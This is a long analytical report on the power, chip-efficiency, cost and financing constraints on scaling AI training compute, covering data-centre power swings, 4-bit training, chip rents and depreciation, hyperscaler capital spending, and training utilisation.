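Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its data centre's power draw fluctuated by tens of megawatts when GPUs paused to exchange data, in a run that used about 16,000 GPUs. If a 1-gigawatt site's draw fell by half during each exchange, demand would drop by 500 megawatts and recover within seconds.

The owner has to size the site for its peak power draw, because cables, transformers and generators overload if the draw exceeds their limits even briefly. Suppose a site draws 1 gigawatt for 80% of the time and half a gigawatt for the rest. It uses 0.9 gigawatts on average, but the owner can't add chips to use the other 0.1, since the new chips would peak at the same time as the rest. This is another reason a site's annual energy use is a poor guide to the power it needs.

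Batteries can smooth the swings in power demand by charging when the chips wait and discharging when the chips resume work. Operators can also limit how fast the chips' power draw changes, or run pointless calculations on them while they wait, which keeps the load steady but wastes energy. Smoothing matters more at a site that is off the grid, because a large grid spreads a sudden change over many power stations, while a few gas engines can't adjust their output fast enough to handle it. So a developer who chooses on-site gas to save time may have to buy batteries too.

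### Will power be the lasting limit?

Patel argues that electricity won't be the constraint in the United States, because the supply chains for engines and turbines are much simpler than those for chips, many companies can enter the market, and buyers can afford to pay twice the usual price. According to his firm's data, hundreds of gigawatts of generating equipment are on order for data centres. He regards labour as a very large constraint, however. Some 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt Abilene site. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts would take about 400,000 people, and the country has around 800,000 electricians. Patel expects developers to pay much higher wages and have factories in Asia assemble large sections of each data centre.

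Evidence from ERCOT and the IEA suggests slower growth. The projects in ERCOT's top tier alone would add 66 gigawatts of demand to a grid whose record peak is 91. The IEA finds that planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed the peak demand those grids can support, and expects that some will never open. It forecasts 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity worldwide by 2030. About 90 of that is for AI, or a little over 20 a year, which is roughly what Patel expected the United States alone to add in 2026.

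The IEA's forecast looks low compared with current construction. Cleanview counts 58 gigawatts of data centres being built in the United States, twice as much as a year earlier and almost half of what the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. For the forecast to be right, developers would have to cancel many projects or slow down soon. The IEA attributes its caution partly to shortages of memory and chip packaging, so the forecast doesn't reflect electricity limits alone. EPRI's 2025 estimate that US AI capacity could pass 50 gigawatts by 2030, up from 5, may also be too low.

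The electricity sources Patel lists could meet US demand through 2030, but with little to spare if chip production grows quickly. If production climbs to between 100 and 200 gigawatts a year in 2030, as in the two growth paths based on the supply of EUV tools, factories will make roughly 300 to 470 gigawatts of AI chips from 2026 to 2030. With 70% of them in the United States and 25% added for cooling and losses, US sites would need 260 to 410 gigawatts. The 200 gigawatts idle outside peak hours and a few hundred from on-site generation could cover the lower figure, but the higher one would take nearly everything on Patel's list. Once data centres are using the idle grid capacity, it can't supply later ones, and by 2030 the United States would need another 90 to 175 gigawatts every year.

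He may also have underestimated politics. In March 2026 he named Texas as a place where developers could avoid much of the red tape, but five months later the state froze grid connections. So far, such delays have moved or postponed particular sites while total capacity has kept growing. Pauses in all nine states that Cleanview lists would make that growth harder to sustain, because developers would have to find other places for two-fifths of their planned capacity.

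### China and the Gulf

Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and China has only three of the 60 or so large sites that Liang describes. Electricity doesn't explain the difference, because China's tighter limit is the supply of advanced chips, which US export controls restrict. *China built an AI campus's first phase at a fifth of US cost* (Linford, 2026) recounts a SemiAnalysis visit to a wind-powered campus in Inner Mongolia whose owner finished the first 120 megawatts within a year, at about a fifth of the US cost. The campus is still only about an eighth the size of New Carlisle. The IEA expects coal to supply about half the electricity for China's AI data centres by 2030, and gas about 60% of the electricity for US data centres, according to TRT Haber.

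The Gulf states have abundant gas and sunshine, and their governments can approve large sites quickly. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than twice the planned size of Fairwater Wisconsin. The campus needs American permission to import the chips, and investors have to consider the risk of war in the region.

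## How much more computation will each chip and each watt deliver?

A 1-gigawatt site filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips has the computing power of about 1 million H100s, compared with 590,000 if it used H100s. If chips keep improving at the rates seen since 2010, a 1-gigawatt site could have the computing power of 2.7 to 3.8 million H100s in four years. Developers may also get a one-off gain by training with numbers that use fewer bits. Both gains are far smaller than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute, so most of that growth has to come from more chips and more power.

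### How fast efficiency has improved

A 2024 Epoch AI study found that the peak FLOP/s per watt of GPUs used for AI training rose about 28% a year from 2010 to 2024. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a rate of roughly 40% a year for leading chips. It also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is inconsistent with that rate because efficiency growing 40% a year doubles in about two years. A doubling time of 2.7 years corresponds to growth of 29% a year.

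The choice of chips probably explains most of the gap between 28% and 40%. EPRI traces the 40% to nine widely used chips, with a confidence interval of 30% to 60%. A set of 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023 gives 26%. The nine are closer to what AI developers buy, but the 40% estimate is fairly old. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gave the same figure before Blackwell was released.

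Nvidia's recent chips fit the lower rate better. The B200, a Blackwell chip from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Its gain over the H100, from 2022, is about 26% a year. Google improved faster with its TPU v6, which is 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e from 13 months earlier. Computers in general have become about 30% more efficient a year since 2000, down from 55% in the half-century before. A rate of 30% a year therefore looks safer than 40% for a forecast to 2030.

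A site's efficiency also depends on everything around the chips. GPUs use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, so eliminating all other power use would let a site do at most 2.5 times as much computation per watt. Some of this overhead is already shrinking. With servers and networks included, the GB200 is about 1.75 times as efficient as the H100.

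### Transistors, silicon and specialised circuits

Smaller transistors take less energy to switch, and for decades this was the main reason chips improved. But transistor density now rises slowly. *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a full new process generation arrives every three years and fits 15% to 20% more transistors into the same area, or 5% to 6% more a year. TSMC's A14 process, due in 2028, should be 20% denser than its 2 nm process, and A13, due a year later, only 6% denser than A14. New processes also save power in other ways, but shrinking transistors alone can't sustain gains of 30% a year.

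The step from the H100 to the B200 involved almost no shrinking, since both use versions of the same 5 nm process. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast, mostly because it has two large logic dies instead of one. Each die is only about 14% faster. The B200's power rating is 1,000 watts, compared with 700 for the H100, so power per die fell from 700 to 500 watts. Together these changes improve computation per watt by about 59%. (EPRI gives 62%, but its own inputs give 59%.)

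A designer can cut power per die by lowering the voltage. The energy needed to charge a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so a 10% reduction in voltage saves 19% of that energy. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, but the designer can make up the lost speed with more silicon. Extra silicon can therefore improve efficiency, although the ratings alone don't show how much of the B200's gain came from this.

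Specialised circuits save energy by reducing the work that surrounds arithmetic, such as fetching and decoding instructions. A general-purpose processor does this for each small piece of work, whereas the matrix units in an AI chip carry out a whole block of multiplications and additions under one instruction. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it can perform per clock cycle, while a 16-bit multiplier alone needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still roughly ten times as many as the multiplication requires. Designers could reduce this overhead further, but a chip with less control logic can run fewer kinds of program.

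In Epoch AI's hardware database, raw operations per second have grown around 20% a year, while total AI performance per chip has grown about 60% a year since 2015. If both figures are right, matrix units and shorter number formats together raised performance by about a third a year.

### Shorter numbers and inflated headlines

The circuit for multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length in bits, so a 16-bit multiplier needs about 16 times as many transistors as a 4-bit one. But in practice, halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed rather than quadrupling it, partly because the chip still has to store and move the numbers.

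The number formats commonly used for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI thinks there is little or no room to go lower. Gains from smaller formats are therefore close to running out, and past trends that include them may overstate future gains.

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, so the reported speedup between the same two chips can vary widely. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, a 2025 report by Nvidia, Blackwell is 2 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16 bits, the same ratio as for the H100, and 4 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16 bits.

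| Comparison | Ratio of speed | Ratio of speed per watt |
|---|---|---|
| B200 at 16 bits, H100 at 16 bits | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| B200 at 8 bits, H100 at 8 bits | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| B200 at 4 bits, H100 at 8 bits | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| B200 at 4 bits, H100 at 16 bits | 9.1 | 6.4 |

Only the first two rows compare chips using the same number format. A developer who can move from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers without harming the model does get the ninefold gain in the last row, but most of it comes from the change of format. The distortion is larger for the GB300, whose 4-bit speed is six times its own 16-bit speed and nearly 14 times the H100's 16-bit speed. Epoch AI avoids the problem in its price comparisons by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits, which gives the H100 the same score at 8 bits as at 16.

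Nvidia has also claimed that the B200 is 25 times as efficient as the H100 for specific inference workloads. EPRI considers peak speed the right basis for large training runs, which developers optimise heavily.

Rubin's headline speed could also overstate its gain in efficiency. The wafer estimates from Chiam and colleagues and from Dylan Patel imply about 2,800 watts of capacity per Rubin GPU, including its share of the server. A Rubin would therefore have to be about 3.4 times as fast as an H100 in the same number format to match the GB200's computation per watt, and almost 6 times as fast to improve on it by 30% a year for two years. A Rubin no more efficient than the GB200 could still have a headline speed nearly 14 times the H100's if the comparison used 4-bit operations for the Rubin and 16-bit operations for the H100.

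### Can a model learn in 4 bits?

Four bits have only 16 possible patterns. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, these represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. To cover a wider range, every block of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which multiplies these values so that the highest matches the largest number in the block. A single outlier can therefore cause small numbers in its block to be rounded to 0. If the largest number is 12, the scale factor is 2, and the chip stores 0.7 as 0.5 and reads it back as 1. If the largest is 60, the scale factor is 10, and 0.7 becomes 0.

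For *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in this format, and trained the same model in 8-bit numbers for comparison. They used four techniques to limit the damage:

- They kept 16% of the linear layers, where most of the arithmetic happens, in 16-bit numbers. Training failed when they converted every linear layer.
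- They mixed the numbers within a block by a reversible transformation (a random Hadamard transform), which spreads an outlier over its neighbours.
- They scaled the parameters in square blocks, so that the forward and backward passes used the same rounded values.
- They rounded gradients, the signals that adjust the parameters, up or down at random, with probabilities that make the average correct.

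Removing any of these made training worse. With all four, the 4-bit model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, stayed within 1% of the 8-bit model's for most of the run and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. Scores on most tests were close. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model got 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. On coding tests, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7% and the 8-bit model 59.5%, a gap the researchers suspect may be noise.

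Nvidia's report is about accuracy and gives no measured training speed, but a rough calculation suggests that moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers speeds up training by well below the advertised factor of two. Suppose the layers left in 16-bit numbers account for 16% of the arithmetic. On a GB200, the other 84% takes half as long as it would in 8 bits, while the 16% takes twice as long. Total time falls to 0.42 + 0.32 = 0.74 of the 8-bit time, so the run is only 1.35 times as fast. In Nvidia's experiments, training stayed stable with fewer layers in 16 bits. With about 6% of the arithmetic in 16 bits, the run would be 1.7 times as fast.

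The higher loss also reduces the benefit of the speed-up. If doubling the training compute lowered a model's loss by 3.5% (an assumption for illustration), making up a 1.5% gap would take about 35% more compute, which would cancel the smaller speed-up. The similar test scores suggest that less extra compute may be needed in practice, and switching to 16-bit numbers near the end of training could narrow the gap.

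Results also depend heavily on the training recipe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten ways of training an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit numbers. After 160 billion tokens, their losses were between 0.87% and 6.5% higher than that of a 16-bit run. The best recipe kept the last four blocks of the model in 16 bits. Each figure comes from a single batch, so small differences are unreliable, and the runs used less than a fiftieth as much data as Nvidia's. 4-bit training works at moderate scale, but neither experiment shows whether it works for the largest models.

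### Why moving data costs more than computing

Ho and colleagues collected typical energy figures for modern chips. A 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), moving one bit across the chip uses about 0.6, and reading one bit from memory uses about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from memory therefore uses about 80 picojoules, as much as 530 operations. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) gives an even higher figure for memory access, though for an older manufacturing process.

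The gap grew because wires haven't improved the way transistors have. At a given voltage, charging a centimetre of wire takes about as much energy as it did 15 years earlier, while the total length of wire on a chip has increased. At its rated power and peak speed, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules per 16-bit operation. If the arithmetic takes 0.15 picojoules, almost four-fifths of the energy goes to other work, mainly moving data and controlling the chip.

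Memory also limits speed. Patel and Singh use the roofline model, in which a chip's speed on a task is the smaller of two numbers:

speed = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte fetched).

A hypothetical chip with a peak of 1e15 FLOP/s and memory that delivers 3e12 bytes a second needs to perform about 333 operations for every byte fetched to reach its peak. A task with 500 operations per byte runs at full speed. If the designer doubles the peak but leaves the memory unchanged, memory limits that task to 1.5e15 FLOP/s, so it runs only 1.5 times as fast.

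Pretraining uses each parameter for thousands of tokens at once, so its large matrix multiplications do many operations per byte fetched from memory. A model writing text for one user must fetch every parameter from memory for each token. With 16-bit numbers, that is about one operation per byte, and the hypothetical chip would run at 0.3% of its peak. Serving many users together raises both figures, because the users share each fetch of the parameters. So faster arithmetic helps pretraining much more than reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time writing attempts.

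Shorter formats also ease the memory limit, because a 4-bit number takes half as many bytes to fetch as an 8-bit one. But the GB300 does arithmetic three times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, so memory is more likely to limit its speed in 4-bit work.

### Larger packages

With transistors shrinking slowly, TSMC plans to put more silicon into each package. It now mass-produces packages of just over five reticles, which hold up to 12 HBM stacks. Its roadmap increases the size to 9.5 reticles in 2027, 14 in 2028 and more than 14 in 2029, when a package could hold 24 compute dies and 24 memory stacks. TSMC says the 2029 package would have 48 times the compute transistors and 34 times the memory bandwidth of a high-end package from 2024.

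Having 24 dies instead of 2 accounts for a factor of 12 in the 48-fold increase. Denser transistors supply the other factor of 4, but only because TSMC assumes that the 2024 package used its 7 nm process. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia was already using a newer one. The plan also stacks compute dies on top of each other, which makes the lower die hard to cool. Many designers use the lower die for memory instead, which would reduce the increase to 24-fold.

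A package with 12 times as many dies does about 12 times the work, but it also draws about 12 times the power and uses 12 times as many dies from the factory. Larger packages save some energy, because data inside a package travels a shorter distance, and some time, because a model spread over fewer packages spends less time waiting for the network. But if the whole 48-fold increase in transistors went to arithmetic, memory bandwidth per transistor would fall by about 30%, making the memory limit somewhat tighter.

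### One gigawatt now and in four years

A GB200 site needs about 830 watts per H100e for computers and networks, or about 1,000 after adding a typical 20% for cooling and other overhead. One gigawatt of site power therefore supports about 1 million H100e. Published estimates for Colossus 2 are roughly consistent with this. They range from 1.1 million H100e (reported by Kiplinger) to 1.5 million (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*) for a site of about 1,320 megawatts, or 0.8 to 1.1 million per gigawatt.

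The table shows a 100-day run at 35% utilisation, with no lost time and 1e15 FLOP/s per H100e. The last two rows assume that the whole site improves as fast as its chips.

| Site with 1 GW of total power | H100e | FLOP in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chips | 590,000 | 1.8e27 |
| GB200 chips | 1.0 million | 3.0e27 |
| After four years at 28% a year | 2.7 million | 8.1e27 |
| After four years at 40% a year | 3.8 million | 1.2e28 |

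Assuming 40% instead of 28% raises the result by 43%. A developer who planned for the higher rate and got the lower one would need 1.43 gigawatts instead of 1 for the same run. Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers could at most double the FLOP in every row, including today's, so a developer who has already switched can't count that gain again.

### How far conventional chips can improve

Ho and colleagues estimated the most efficient processor that engineers could build with CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all chips today. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

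energy per operation = (heat per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²).

Physics sets a minimum for the heat released per switch. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least about 3e-21 joules, the Landauer limit, and reliable switching needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. One estimate uses a range of 30 to 3,000 switches per 4-bit operation. It also assumes that wire length per transistor could fall from about 240 nanometres to between 12.5 and 190, and voltage from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6.

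They then drew random values from these ranges many times. The central estimate is 4.7e15 4-bit operations per joule, and one standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction. If a 16-bit operation takes 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, as they assumed, the central estimate leaves room for a 207-fold improvement over the H100.

The factor of 207 depends on that conversion. By the same method, the B200 is about 130 times below the limit at 16 bits. But at 4 bits it does about 9e12 operations per joule, which is more than 500 times below the limit, because real chips gain much less efficiency from shorter numbers than the assumed factor of 16.

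A 207-fold improvement on the H100 would take about 22 years at 28% a year, or about 16 years at 40%. Since the H100 came out in 2022, chips would reach the limit between about 2038 and 2044, or between 2033 and 2037 if the true limit is five times lower. Both ranges fall after 2030, although progress may slow well before chips reach the limit.

The estimate may be too optimistic. It counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out moving data to and from memory, which already uses far more energy than arithmetic. It also allows for much smaller transistors than the industry expects soon. In a 2022 industry roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates falls only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

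Other kinds of hardware could get past the limit. Ho and colleagues exclude circuits that recover the energy stored in their transistors instead of losing it as heat, and chips that compute with light or inside memory. Of the alternatives Patel and Singh review, they consider computing in memory the most promising in the near term, and expect it to work alongside GPUs. They judge that optical chips aren't ready for production use with the largest models.

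## What does compute cost to buy and to run?

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs roughly $35 billion to $50 billion to build, and its electricity costs about $0.6 billion a year. Spread over five years, a $50 billion construction cost comes to $10 billion a year, about 16 times the electricity bill. The amount of compute a budget buys therefore depends mainly on the price of chips and servers and on how many years they stay useful.

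### What one gigawatt costs to build

Patel's estimate of $50 billion, from March 2026, is a round figure for the whole site. His firm, SemiAnalysis, gives prices for Nvidia's GB200, which comes in racks of 72 GPUs. A rack costs a large cloud company about $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items. At 2,090 watts per GPU, a gigawatt runs about 6,600 racks, so the computing equipment costs

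6,600 × $3.9 million ≈ $26 billion.

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that a gigawatt of data center capacity costs about $35 billion. GPUs make up 39% of that. Mechanical and electrical systems account for close to a third, or nearly $12 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. Generators and turbines are about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%.

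Company accounts offer a check that doesn't rely on analysts' prices. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centres. If $26 billion is 65% of the cost, a gigawatt costs $40 billion in total. The true figure may be lower, because a company expanding this fast pays for buildings well before it fills them.

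Patel's estimate is probably higher because he was discussing Nvidia's newer Rubin chips and because servers had become more expensive by then. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, when memory prices jumped in early 2026, server makers raised their own prices by far more than their costs had risen.

Manufacturing the chips is a small part of a site's cost. HBM accounts for most of an AI chip's component cost, but Bernstein estimates that memory makers, foundries and makers of chipmaking tools each receive only 3% to 4% of the site's cost. Much of a GPU's price is the designer's profit margin, so stronger competition could make compute cheaper even without better chips.

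### Why the price of electricity matters little

*Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) reports that US industrial customers pay about 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity. A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 TWh a year, which costs $0.61 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Dividing $50 billion by five years ignores the return that investors expect. Epoch AI accounts for it with a capital recovery factor, the share of the purchase price that an owner has to earn back each year:

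factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n),

where r is the yearly rate of return and n is the equipment's life in years. Epoch uses 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings. If $50 billion splits in the same proportions as Alphabet's spending, the yearly cost is

$32.5 billion × 0.24 + $17.5 billion × 0.13 ≈ $10 billion.

This matches the simple division, because buildings last much longer than five years and that offsets the investors' return.

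In Epoch's own model, a gigawatt of GB200 servers costs $8.5 billion a year in total. Epoch assumes that the servers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, with a PUE of 1.14 and electricity at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The site then uses 7.1 TWh a year, which costs $0.59 billion, or 7% of the total. Servers and networks cost about $6 billion a year at prices from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm. Epoch used the same prices, so its model isn't fully independent of SemiAnalysis. The remaining $2 billion or so covers the building, power equipment, repairs, staff, taxes, land and water.

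If the price of electricity doubled, Epoch's total would rise by only 7%. Electricity would have to cost about $1.14 per kilowatt-hour, 16 times the usual price, to match the cost of the equipment. But if $50 billion worth of equipment stood idle for six months because the site had no power, the owner would lose about $5 billion.

Electricity would be a larger share of the cost if equipment became much cheaper or lasted much longer. If a gigawatt of equipment cost $15 billion and lasted ten years, electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would be almost 30% of the combined cost. Recent chips, however, cost more per watt. SemiAnalysis puts an eight-GPU H100 server at $250,000 with networking and storage, or about $22 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $26 billion for the newer GB200. The GB200 still costs about a third less per H100e.

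Electricity also matters more once the owner has paid for a chip and only has to decide whether to keep running it. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, uses about 1.7 kilowatts, which costs 12 cents an hour. It rents for many times that, so the electricity bill alone is no reason to switch it off. But at a site with no spare power, the owner may replace an H100 long before the price of electricity makes it unprofitable to run, because a GB200 could do about 1.75 times as much work with the same electricity.

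### The cost and rent of a chip-hour

Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to buy and run if it works for five years. At SemiAnalysis's prices, the GPU and its share of the server, network and storage cost about $31,000, or 71 cents for each of the 43,800 hours in five years. Electricity adds 12 cents, and the rest pays for the building, financing, spare parts and staff. An owner who rents the chip out at $2 an hour earns a 30% margin. (Patel says about 35%, but his figures give 30%.) In early 2026 some AI developers agreed to pay as much as $2.40 an hour on contracts of two to three years, which raises the margin to as much as 42%.

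These prices also give a rough cost for a training run. At 35% utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.3e18 FLOP an hour, so the 5e26 FLOP estimated for Grok 4 would take about 400 million H100-hours. That comes to about $560 million at cost, or $950 million at a rent of $2.40 an hour. Neither figure includes experiments or salaries.

H100 rental prices rose sharply during 2026. A SemiAnalysis survey of more than 100 market participants found that the hourly price on one-year contracts rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Advertised prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay, because most rentals are privately negotiated contracts of six months or more.

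Long contracts signed early protect developers from rising rents. Patel says most of OpenAI's compute is on five-year deals, so higher rents mainly affect the capacity it adds. Anthropic had been more cautious and had to look for more capacity after prices had gone up.

### Why old chips gained value

A new chip normally makes older ones worth less, because nobody would pay more to use an old chip than the same work costs on a new one. Patel says that every two years Nvidia triples or quadruples performance while raising the price by 50% to 100%. On that basis, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 should rent for about $1 in 2026, when Blackwell is plentiful, and $0.70 in 2027, when Rubin is plentiful too.

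In 2026, buyers couldn't get enough new chips. SemiAnalysis reported that spring that customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Higher server prices had also led some operators to delay or abandon new installations. Customers who needed compute immediately had to bid for existing chips, and the price could rise as high as the value of what those chips could produce.

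Patel says an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier because the models had improved. He points out that GPT-5.4 uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-4, so an H100 can generate more text with it, and customers will pay more for the better text. Some owners renewed H100 contracts at the original price after two or three years, and some customers signed up for another four years.

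Rents for newer chips rose too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which found that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its larger memory may explain much of the difference between those two.

### How many years does a chip stay useful?

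In their accounts, companies spread the cost of equipment over its expected useful life. Alphabet uses six years for most servers and networking equipment. With straight-line depreciation, which charges the same amount every year, $32.5 billion of such equipment costs $5.4 billion a year over six years, or $10.8 billion a year over three. In Epoch's model, which also includes financing, a gigawatt costs $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill.

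According to Patel, the investor Michael Burry argues that the true life is three years or less. *Depreciation* (2025), a blog post, compares AI chips with Bitcoin-mining machines. More efficient versions made those machines uneconomic after about 16 months, but their owners wrote them off over five years, which inflated their reported profits. A follow-up post, *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026), argues that straight-line depreciation doesn't match how a machine's earnings fall as it ages.

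Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour in its first year, and the rent drops each year so that it halves every two years. The rent would average about $1.12 an hour over five years, which is less than the $1.40 an hour the chip costs. Its owner would lose money even though the chip was still working and rented out at the end.

The comparison with Bitcoin mining is weaker. The Bitcoin network pays out a preset number of new coins however many machines are mining, so each new machine reduces what the others earn, whereas demand for AI compute has grown. Electricity is also the main running cost of a mining machine, while an H100's rental price could fall by more than 90% and still cover the cost of its electricity.

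Rents in 2026 are strong evidence that the H100's useful life is longer than three years. An H100 installed in late 2023 was about three years old in October 2026 and could rent for nearly twice its full hourly cost. Andreessen Horowitz found that rents for every GPU it tracked were 9% to 143% above what six-year straight-line depreciation would imply. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and SemiAnalysis helps arrange rentals, so both have an interest in this market. A larger problem is that all these prices come from a shortage. Chips bought in 2026 will be three years old in 2029, and if supply has caught up with demand by then, they may lose value as fast as in Patel's calculation for a well-supplied market.

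While the world's stock of chips triples every year, chips more than three years old make up only about 4% of it. If growth slowed to 30% a year, they would make up almost half, and retiring them early would remove a large part of the total.

### How much compute the money buys

The amount of compute that companies buy in a year grows according to

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in compute per dollar.

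Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The table combines that rate with several levels of spending growth, starting from the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026.

| Spending | Growth in spending | Growth in compute bought |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0% | 1.3-fold |
| $1 trillion in 2027 | 37% | 1.8-fold |
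| $1.16 trillion in 2027 | 59% | 2.1-fold |
| At the pace of the third quarter of 2026 | 84% | 2.4-fold |
| Tripling every year | 200% | 3.9-fold |

The fourth row is close to the 2.5-fold yearly growth that Epoch found in chip sales. The last row shows how fast spending would have to grow for the whole market to match OpenAI's fourfold yearly growth. Even with flat spending, if the world bought 33 million H100e in 2026, the same money would buy about 43 million in 2027, and the stock would grow by about 80%.

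Shortages can cancel the gain from better chips. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, enough to offset a typical year's gain for a developer who rents at current prices. Spending also takes time to turn into compute. Patel says a large part of Google's 2026 budget pays for turbine deposits and buildings that will open in 2027.

### Who pays, and how much more they plan to spend

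Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This spending takes most of the operating profit of the four hyperscalers, the large cloud companies leading the construction. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending by these four companies and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

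Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the *Financial Times*, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more that quarter than their operations brought in, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. The four companies therefore had a combined shortfall of about $27 billion.

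Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are still raising their spending plans. In January they expected to spend about $640 billion in total in 2026. By October the range was $720 billion to $740 billion, with about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Alphabet, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Fitzgerald thinks the total is likely to reach $1 trillion in 2027. Bank of America's estimate for that year goes up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, though it may cover more than these four companies. SpaceX plans to raise its spending from $88 billion to $278 billion.

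These figures leave out some commitments. Meta is paying a fifth of the $41 billion cost of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

Companies increasingly borrow to cover the gap. The four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and under Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027, the hyperscalers would be about $163 billion short of cash. Investors have become more cautious, and the four lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter reports. It is uncertain whether spending can keep its pace until 2030. However, Epoch studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers.

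In the longer run, AI companies have to pay for compute with revenue from customers. Patel estimated in March that Anthropic would need 4 more gigawatts of compute, rented at $10 billion a year each, to serve $60 billion of additional revenue. Each gigawatt serving customers would bring in $15 billion a year, $5 billion more than its rent. If Anthropic had no outside funding and no other expenses, it could pay for one gigawatt of research and training for every two that serve customers.

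## How much is lost between a chip's rated speed and useful training?

Published training runs have turned between about 14% (Reflection's Beam) and 37% (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) of their chips' rated speed into finished training. These percentages are utilisation multiplied by goodput. Most of the loss comes from low utilisation, which affects a run even when nothing breaks. Failures cause less of the loss on clusters of 10,000 to 30,000 chips, but their share grows with the number of chips. On 100,000 chips, a run that restarted every chip after each failure could lose more than half its time.

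### How thousands of chips share one model

A large model doesn't fit on one chip. Stored as 16-bit numbers, 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Adam, the usual method for adjusting parameters, stores extra numbers that need about six times as much memory as the parameters, according to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*. The parameters and these extra numbers together take up about 5.7 terabytes, the full memory of 71 H100s.

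The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, until the backward pass has used them. A model like GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, needs 275 gigabytes to store the activations for a single sequence of 2,048 tokens, according to the formula in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022).

Developers therefore divide the work in several ways at once.

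| Method | What a chip (or group of chips) holds | What it sends | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every matrix in its layers | Partial results | Four times per layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | Activations, and later gradients | Whenever work passes to the next layers on another chip |
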